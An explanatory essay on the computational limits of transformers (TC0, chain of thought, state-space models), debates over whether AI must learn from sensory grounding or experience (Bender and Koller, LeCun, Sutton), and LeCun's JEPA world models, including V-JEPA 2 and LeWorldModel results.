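Whether TC0 differs from NC1 apparently remains an open question, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI published in October, and none of the titles describes a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that a quantity called the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications to compute.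 The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits.

Another theorist, Scott Aaronson, writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was so impressed by that week's results that he now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. P ≠ NP would mean that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But that proof would not by itself show that TC0 and NC1 differ, because both lie inside P.

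One limit needs no such assumption. A transformer that answers in a single pass cannot compute the permanent of arbitrarily large tables of numbers. Theorists proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the most strictly defined version of TC0, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* shows that transformers lie inside it.

### Five objects and n swaps

Suppose five objects stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order.

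| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

A network can do this in parallel by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,024 take ten and a million take about twenty. Each extra round needs extra layers, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers once the list is long enough.

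There is a quicker method for two objects, because their final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and threshold circuits are good at counting. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four objects. A fixed-depth shortcut for five would prove that TC0 and NC1 are equal, because combining rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC1, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains. "Complete" means that every other NC1 problem can be translated into it.

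That result is about rearrangements in general, but it also holds for even rearrangements alone, the ones that take an even number of swaps, and it carries over to single swaps. Any even rearrangement of five objects can be done in exactly four swaps, if necessary by making a swap and then undoing it, so a circuit that tracked 4n swaps could combine n even rearrangements. Nobody has proved that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can't do this, so *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) has to assume that it can't.

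Writing down the order after every swap makes the task easy, because the model needs only the previous order and the next swap to work out the next one. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The same few layers can look up the entry for each swap, however long the list is.

### What written steps and extra layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalised the example. If an idealised computer called a Turing machine can solve a problem in t(n) steps, then some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens before it answers:

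$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last stored at its current place in memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that a transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates by writing roughly T tokens, in effect one gate's output after another.

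*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can track swaps by using extra layers instead of writing extra text, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

| Resources before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No written steps, or about log n of them | only TC0 functions |
| About n written steps | anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the swaps |
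| Polynomially many written steps | exactly the problems in P |
| About log n layers, no written steps | the swaps, and whether two points in a network are connected |

These constructions use a slightly idealised transformer, which splits attention evenly among the highest-scoring positions and can select parts of a hidden state before normalising it. The results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means a million tokens of reasoning.

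The layer results show how much a transformer of ordinary size can do in a single pass. The construction for tracking n swaps needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000. For a chatbot, the theoretical limit could thus lie beyond the length of most inputs.

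The figures for networks of points are less useful, because the construction also requires n³ filler tokens for a network of n points. By a similar formula, 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points, but even 128 points would require about two million filler tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers to combine even rearrangements of five objects, using 100 million sequences. For each size, they took the best training run and found the longest sequence on which the model was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers d needed for n rearrangements was close to

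$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 313. Extra width helped far less. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model, from 512 to 1,024 numbers per position, raised the number of rearrangements from about 23 to about 30.

Looped transformers can get the extra depth by repeating their layers. But if another widely held conjecture is true, even logarithmic depth is not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

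### Which other networks share the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the limits come from processing a whole text at once, and replacing attention with something equally parallel would not remove them.

State-space models are the obvious test. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal extended the TC0 bound to several of them in 2024, including Mamba, in a paper called *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. These models update a summary h at each token:

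$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

In Mamba, A<sub>t</sub> is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each number in the summary by its own factor. The order of the factors doesn't change their product, so a shallow circuit can combine them all at once. But the order of swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B.

A different matrix removes this obstacle. DeltaNet, another network with a linear update, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a list of numbers of length 1 and β is a number. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two entries:

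$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, which rules out exact swaps, but developers can raise the limit to 2, which allows them. Software can still combine the matrices in pairs during training, in a number of rounds that grows with log n. A network can therefore track any number of swaps with only a small loss of parallelism.

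Classic recurrent networks escape the limit more directly. They compute each new state from the previous state and the next token, using a non-linear function. One with a distinct state for each of the 120 orders could follow the swaps for as long as they continued, in a single pass and without writing anything. But a text of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential steps, in training as well as use, whereas a 32-layer transformer processes it in 32 layers. This is a large part of why developers switched to transformers.

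Companies have also released hybrids that mix attention with recurrent layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H (2025) uses Mamba-2 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a variant of DeltaNet. Hybrids are attractive mainly because a recurrent layer's fixed-size summary takes up less memory than the record that attention needs for a long text. A fixed stack of attention and Mamba-2 layers still computes only TC0 functions, so the bound applies to Nemotron-H too. A DeltaNet hybrid could in principle compute functions outside TC0, but it is hard to tell from released models whether this helps in practice. Those models also differ from their rivals in training data, and they can write out their reasoning, which lifts the limit anyway.

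### What a network can compute and what it learns

Many well-known failures of language models have nothing to do with these theorems. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed more steps in sequence. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, it was right only 59% of the time. Multiplication is in TC0 and three-digit numbers are short inputs, so the theorem can't explain the errors. The problem was learnability, meaning that training had not found weights that multiply reliably.

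Later models do much better on long calculations when they can write out their reasoning, as Sinha and colleagues showed with their running-total test. When they couldn't, the large models in that test could reliably add only a handful of numbers. Adding a list of numbers is also in TC0, so these models did far less than a transformer can theoretically do in a single pass.

On the rearrangement task, by contrast, training came close to the theoretical optimum. The models needed 4.8 extra layers each time the sequence doubled in length, compared with 4 in the best construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. But they trained only on this task and received the correct intermediate result at every position, which ordinary text seldom provides.

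A failure of learnability may be easier to fix than a failure of expressivity, because better data or a different objective may be enough. For instance, Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle became easy once they trained the models to write the path backwards. Failures of learnability are also weaker reasons to reject an architecture.

### From language models to all neural networks

In BLOG@CACM's *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, the AI researcher Walid Saba uses the failures of language models to draw a conclusion about all deep neural networks. He reports that the most advanced models of the time failed simple planning tasks that a child could solve, and he mocks the idea that "mere next token prediction" could bring us close to AGI. He concludes that reliable AI is impossible without symbolic knowledge and reasoning.

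The planning failures can't support that conclusion by themselves, because the models that failed were left-to-right transformers and other networks might have succeeded. Adding the circuit theorems, which Saba does not use, would not be enough either. They suggest that a transformer will fail at long planning problems if it has to answer immediately, but writing out intermediate steps lifts that limit, and recurrent networks do not share the TC0 bound.

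Saba argues that all deep networks represent concepts only by similarity and have no notion of identity, so they cannot store a symbol and refer back to it. The argument is broad enough for a claim about all deep networks, but it is wrong about what they can compute.

In their chain-of-thought proof, Merrill and Sabharwal needed a transformer to find the one position in memory that matched a given number exactly. They encoded each number as a list of four numbers of total length 1. The similarity between the codes for q and k, which attention can compute, is then

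$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

This equals 1 only when q and k are the same. For 3 and 3 it is exactly 1, and for 3 and 4 it is about 0.997. A network precise enough to tell these values apart can therefore test for identity by measuring similarity. With enough written steps, it can then carry out any symbolic procedure that runs in polynomial time. Saba could still argue that training rarely produces networks that do this reliably. That is a claim about learnability, and a few failed tests of 2024 models are weak evidence for it.

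He also argues that AI can never automate programming because of the halting problem, which is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. But human programmers face the same limit, and they manage by writing programs they can show will stop. The halting problem applies equally to the symbolic systems Saba recommends, so it gives no reason to prefer them to neural networks.

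The same is true of other limits that would cover every neural network. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow uses the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. He writes that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of network weights fails at a problem like this. The proof would also have to show that every other efficient algorithm fails, so it would count against symbolic programs just as much. Fortnow adds that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that do well on the cases people care about, because the theorem would be about the hardest cases.

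## Is the fault in learning from text?

Some critics blame a model's training data rather than its architecture, and they make two different complaints. LeCun's is that text gives a system too little contact with the world it describes. Sutton's is that a system shouldn't learn by imitating people, which would apply even if it watched them on film. Changing the data can answer one complaint and leave the other:

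| System and training | Sensory data | Results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, on written text | no | no |
| V-JEPA, on recorded video | yes | no |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind's theorem prover), with a proof checker | no | yes |
| A robot that learns by trial and error | yes | yes |

### The octopus argument

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends.

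In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages in English through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one castaway's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that person's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

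Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 a similar question about a bear and got useless replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice. They were trained on far more than two castaways' messages, including a great deal of text about bears. This refutes the claim that a system can't learn to answer such questions from text, but Bender and Koller can still say that the chatbot doesn't know what its answer means. No particular failure follows from that claim, so it has little bearing on AGI if AGI is defined by the tasks a system can do.

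### The NYU debate

The dispute over learning from text is part of an older one about whether symbols in a computer need a connection to the senses, the body or the outside world to mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces the idea that thought depends on the senses back to Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume.

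New York University held a debate on this question in March 2023. The announcement, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* (NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness), lists LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning on the "yes" side and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan on the "no" side. LeCun's slide on compounding errors comes from this debate, although that argument would apply equally to a model with cameras.

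The philosopher Chalmers (2023) gave a qualified no in his slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He recalls the medieval philosopher Avicenna's "floating man", who comes into existence in mid-air without any sensations and can still think about himself. Chalmers accepts that a system without senses couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, but says it could think about mathematics and logic, and form hypotheses about the outside world.

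A 2022 experiment by Pavlick and Roma Patel supports the "no" side. They showed language models what a word such as "left" means in a small grid world, then tested them on related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could apply several words the researchers hadn't demonstrated. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect them to the grid. But the grid was only described in text, so this was a very limited kind of grounding.

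### The four-year-old and the language model

LeCun's best-known argument for grounding compares the text that a large model reads with what a child sees by the age of four. His 2024 slides give these totals in bytes:

$$\text{text} = 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 2 = 2 \times 10^{13}$$

$$\text{child} = 16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{nerve fibres} \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}$$

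The child's total is about 58 times the model's, which LeCun gives as "50 times more data". The arithmetic is right, but one of the inputs is doubtful.

| Input | LeCun's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake in four years | 16,000 | About 11 hours a day, which is reasonable |
| Fibres in the two optic nerves | 2 million | The usual estimate is about a million per eye |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | Probably much too high; other estimates imply 0.06 to 0.6 |
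| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | About right for the largest models of 2024 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | Enough to number 65,536 different tokens, a realistic vocabulary |

LeCun's figures imply that the optic nerves carry 160 megabits per second, while other estimates are around 1 to 10. At 10 megabits per second, the child receives 3.6 times as much data as the model, but at 1 megabit the model receives nearly three times as much as the child. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun has since changed his figures, and in July 2026 he put the totals for the child and the model at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes each, which removes the fifty-fold gap.

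Even a correct byte count would measure only the raw signal. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives many bytes and learns very little. Text is redundant too. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, that token carries only 3 bits of new information, instead of the 16 in LeCun's calculation.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objects that language is already a compressed form of human knowledge. LeCun replies that it is only a rough approximation of what people perceive, and that we plan physical tasks using mental models that have little to do with words. Byte counts can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure what the data contains.

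Counting words gives the opposite result. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words in four years, on very generous assumptions. LeCun's model was trained on 7.5 trillion, over 70,000 times as many. The child may make up for this by seeing and touching things, or may have a better way of learning. Only the first explanation would make learning from text the problem. People born blind also become generally intelligent, so visual data can't be essential, though blind children still learn from touch, sound and their own actions.

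One of LeCun's favourite examples supports the second explanation. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, he says in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, while AI developers have "millions of hours of training data of people driving cars" but still don't have self-driving cars. If so, a lack of sensory data isn't the main problem with self-driving cars.

### Sutton's case against imitation

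Sutton wants an agent to act, see the result and learn from it. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. More video of people driving wouldn't satisfy him, because a system that learns from it is still copying people.

Text contains many reports of actions and their results, such as "I dropped the glass and it shattered", so a model that predicts text well must learn something about consequences. But watching or reading may not reveal whether one thing causes another. The needle of a barometer falls before a storm, for example, and an observer might wonder whether the needle causes the storm. An agent that can move the needle can soon find out by pushing it down and seeing whether a storm follows.

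David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton also argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that this data by definition lacks new discoveries. A system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. Silver and Sutton write that a system trained 5,000 years ago on human thought might have explained physical events as the work of spirits.

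Their criticism extends to reinforcement learning from human ratings, because a system can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from somebody who had eaten the cake. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, and a little feedback from the user could correct which measures it uses.

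Patel's main objection was that imitation gives a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. Suppose a model trained on text solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success for training to reinforce. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Sutton replied that imitation can't supply prior knowledge, because nothing in the training defines a right thing to say. This seems too strong for tasks with a checker, because the model gets some answers right before reinforcement learning starts and the checker can identify those answers.

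Critics of imitation disagree about whether it is harmful or merely insufficient. Sutton also told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. He sounded more relaxed in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, where he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed accepted any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But Silver's new company uses no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by one of its investors.

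### What reinforcement learning added

AlphaProof is a good test of Sutton's argument because it combines a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks every step. Silver and Sutton report that it became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ahead of methods that relied more on human data. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

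It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a language model has already learned by imitation. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, which is still very useful because a user wants one right answer.

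Those models were much weaker than today's. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude is better evidence that language models can go beyond imitation, since nobody had written such a proof for Claude to copy. Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A mathematician guided the work, and the proof doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning. But it does refute the claim that a system which starts by imitating text can only repeat what people already know.

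### What images and video added

The evidence on sensory data is weaker. Chalmers notes in his 2023 slides that people once expected models trained on images as well as text to reason better than text-only models. On tasks that both could attempt, the extra training sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. He suggests that a picture may carry more information than a sentence, but that a model can make up for this with more text.

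These were mostly tests of general reasoning, where one might expect images to matter least. Bergen's *Large Language Models are impressive but we still need grounding* looks at abilities closer to the physical world. He gave people and language models the same tests, including some on affordances (what one can do with an object), and measured how much of the variation in people's answers the models could explain. He concludes that explaining human thought still requires grounding. But a machine might solve the same problems differently, so this doesn't show that AI needs grounding too.

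LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that the image capabilities of language models were "hacks", because developers had not trained the models on video to understand the physical world. He also described about ten years of failed attempts to make networks learn by predicting the missing parts of images and videos. These networks learned poor features, but the same architecture learned good ones when researchers trained it on images with labels or written descriptions. In these experiments, sensory data alone was not enough, and adding text helped.

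LeCun proposes JEPA, which keeps the sensory data but changes what the network predicts. Dina reports that video models from LeCun's company, AMI Labs, can spot physically impossible events. This shows that a network can learn some physics from video, but not that a language model trained on the same video would fail to. To find out how much the video contributes, researchers would need to train two networks of the same design with the same amount of computation, one on text alone and one on text and video, then test both on unfamiliar physical problems. None of the comparisons above does this.

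### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun now concedes some of what he denied in his 2024 slides. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report of a Korea Herald story, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not. As evidence, he pointed to the lack of robots that can do a job without being trained for it and of Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can.

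The gap is real, but it has several possible causes. Robots need good hands as well as good models, and self-driving cars have to be very reliable because a mistake can kill someone. Waymo already runs driverless taxis in limited areas, which counts as Level 4 automation. The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also has about 17 years of experience moving around in the world.

LeCun's restated claim could also be true even if language models reach AGI, in the sense of matching people across most intellectual tasks. A system could do the work of a mathematician, a programmer and a lawyer without being able to load a dishwasher. If general intelligence has to include physical skills, his argument is much stronger.

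### Changing the data without changing the network

Developers could act on both complaints without giving up transformers, token prediction or gradient descent. LeCun notes in his 2024 slides that tokens can represent image patches and pieces of speech as well as words. They could also represent a robot's movements. A transformer could then predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement, and gradient descent could adjust the transformer's weights when the prediction was wrong. LeCun told Fridman that his failed image experiments used a good architecture and that the training method was at fault. Silver and Sutton write that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for agents that learn from experience.

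Sutton also raised a separate complaint with Patel, about gradient descent. He says it finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work well on new problems. As evidence, he points out that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. If he is right, a robot trained by gradient descent would have the same problem, even if it learned everything from its own experience.

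## Are the proposed successors still deep learning?

Critics of language models are building several systems to replace them, and nearly all of these are neural networks that learn by gradient descent. They differ from language models in what the network predicts, what data it learns from, or when it learns. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has the most published research of these systems.

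### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun wants machines to learn from video, but much of what happens in a video is unpredictable. When somebody drops a bottle, we know that it will fall and may splash, but nobody can predict every droplet. Suppose a ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a faint ball on each side. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports LeCun's view that pixel prediction fails because it produces blurry averages like this.

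JEPA predicts a summary of the missing video, which can leave such details out. A context encoder turns the visible part of the video, x, into a list of numbers called a representation. A target encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A predictor then tries to work out the second representation from the first. With E for the context encoder, Ē for the target encoder and P for the predictor, the training loss is the distance between the prediction and the target:

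$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert$$

In the example, the target representation might record that the ball has bounced but not in which direction. The predictor can predict this representation correctly every time, and the system never has to generate an image.

The objection about blurry averages applies less to today's video generators. The blur comes from the squared-error penalty, whereas a diffusion model draws one possible outcome, so it can show a sharp ball on one side. LeCun's argument about efficiency is stronger, because a video generator uses computation on every blade of grass, while a robot may only need to know roughly where things are.

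### Why JEPA can collapse

The encoders can also leave out too much. If both output the number 7 whatever the video shows, and the predictor also outputs 7, the loss is zero but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Next-token prediction avoids it because the targets are fixed words, so a model that makes the same prediction everywhere has a high loss.

The usual protection is to make the target encoder a slow copy of the context encoder. After each training step, its weights move slightly towards the context encoder's:

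$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow m\,\bar{\theta} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With m at 0.999, for example, the target encoder's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the trained encoder's weights at each step. As *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains, gradients do not update the target encoder directly, so training can't lower the loss by making the target easier. This usually works, but a constant output would still have a loss of zero. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists have only a limited understanding of why training does not produce a constant output.

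Another method is to freeze a pretrained encoder. The frozen encoder can't collapse, but the system can represent only what that encoder picks up.

LeWorldModel, which LeCun helped to develop, uses neither method. It has a single encoder and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term compares the predicted representation of the next frame with the actual one. The second, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A collapsed encoder puts every value at the same point, far from a bell curve, so the penalty is large. The weight of this term, λ, is normally 0.1.

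The whole model has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and gradient descent trains them together. SIGReg may not suit all data, however. In *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* (2026), which applied JEPA to patients' health records, training with SIGReg collapsed in preliminary runs, while training with the slow-copy method stayed stable.

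### V-JEPA 2

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* tests the idea on a much larger scale. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun (2025), trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and used the slow-copy method to prevent collapse. The encoder and the predictor are again transformers.

A robot cannot learn from video alone what its own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, a transformer with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next frame's representation from the earlier frames and the arm's movements.

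The robot receives a picture of the goal. The software tries out many movements in the model and looks for those whose predicted result is closest to the goal's representation. The robot makes the first movement, and the software then plans again from a new camera image. Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

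| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks are simple and the robot had help. For picking and placing, it received pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

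V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive, predicting one frame at a time, and Assran and colleagues report that errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. This is LeCun's best-known complaint about language models, and it also applies to his own alternative. The robot compensates by observing the real scene after every movement.

JEPA can also be used with language models rather than replacing them. When Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of around 8 billion weights on several tests.

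### Results from LeCun's circle in 2026

Two preprints from late May 2026 examine what JEPA learns and how reliable it is. In the first, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study LeJEPA, a version that uses SIGReg and no predictor. They imagine a world that a few hidden quantities describe completely, such as an object's position and speed. A camera turns these quantities into images in some complicated way, and the question is whether the encoder can recover them from the images.

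Klindt and colleagues prove that it can if the hidden quantities are independent and Gaussian and change in a certain simple way. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give similar outputs for two nearby moments. Let ρ be the correlation between a hidden quantity at the first moment and at the second. Any output of the encoder is a mixture of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w that add up to one. Its correlation between the two moments is then

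$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \leq \rho$$

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training therefore favours outputs that are linear in the hidden quantities. The best encoder recovers those quantities up to a rotation or reflection. For example, it might describe a position by north-east and north-west instead of north and east. Distances stay the same, so a plan to get closer to a goal works equally well in either description.

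The second half of the proof is less encouraging for LeCun, because it shows that among worlds of this general kind, the guarantee holds only when the hidden quantities are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the arm's positions from a Gaussian distribution, the true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the encoder's output. When the positions came from recordings of an agent pursuing goals, the angles never explained more than 50%. The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause of the drop.

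Klindt and colleagues recommend training on data from something close to random exploration. That may be hard to reconcile with learning from internet video, where people mostly do things for a purpose. Later papers try to relax the conditions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to quantities that lie on curved surfaces, such as the angles of a two-joint arm, which wrap around. *DSReg* (2026) offers a way to separate hidden quantities that may still be mixed in a single output.

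The other May preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tests how well such models cope with small changes. It uses Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. In a separate robustness test, its success rate started lower and dropped sharply when the researchers changed what the scene looked like.

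| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The colour of the background has no effect on how a block moves, so JEPA is supposed to ignore it. But the training loss only rewards ignoring what is unpredictable, and a background that never changes is perfectly predictable. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) found a similar weakness when background noise cut LeWorldModel's planning success from 86% to 67%. These are small models with narrow training data, so the results do not show that a JEPA trained on varied video would be as brittle.

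According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, LeCun and Balestriero claimed in October that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This argument favours better data over greater size and does not challenge neural networks as a class.

### Energy-based models

LeCun classes JEPA as an energy-based model. Such a model uses an energy function, which gives a low number to an answer that fits the question and a high number to one that doesn't. V-JEPA 2-AC plans this way, using the distance between the predicted result and the goal as the energy.

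Energies need not add up to anything, whereas probabilities must add up to one. To turn the energy of a text y into a probability, one has to divide by a sum over every possible text:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(y')}}$$

A language model avoids this sum by predicting one token at a time. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, it compares V choices at each of T steps, or V × T in total. A model that scores whole texts has to sum over all V<sup>T</sup> possible texts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, that is a million choices compared with about 10<sup>94</sup> texts.

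Energy-based models avoid the sum by not computing probabilities, but two difficulties remain. Training has to raise the energy of wrong answers as well as lower the energy of right ones. Otherwise every answer ends up with low energy, which is collapse again. The system also has to search a vast number of possibilities for a low-energy answer. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement because it tried 800 candidates, sampled new ones near the best, and repeated this ten times.

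A global score is most useful when answers are easier to check than to produce. A finished Sudoku is easy to check, but a model has to work out which completions of the grid are valid to give the exact probability of the first missing digit. An energy function only has to check completed grids, and a search algorithm uses it to find a valid one.

Using an energy function changes how a system arrives at its answer, but not necessarily how it is built or trained. The function can be a transformer trained on text by gradient descent. Even an ordinary language model defines an energy for a whole text, namely the sum of its next-token penalties.

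### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop these ideas. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in a seed round announced in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, a co-founder of the health-care company Nabla, runs AMI Labs from Paris.

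AMI Labs says it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan. LeCun expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. In June, the company had about a dozen staff and no product. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Investors take the idea seriously enough to fund it, but the published experiments are so far the only evidence that it works.

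### Generative world models

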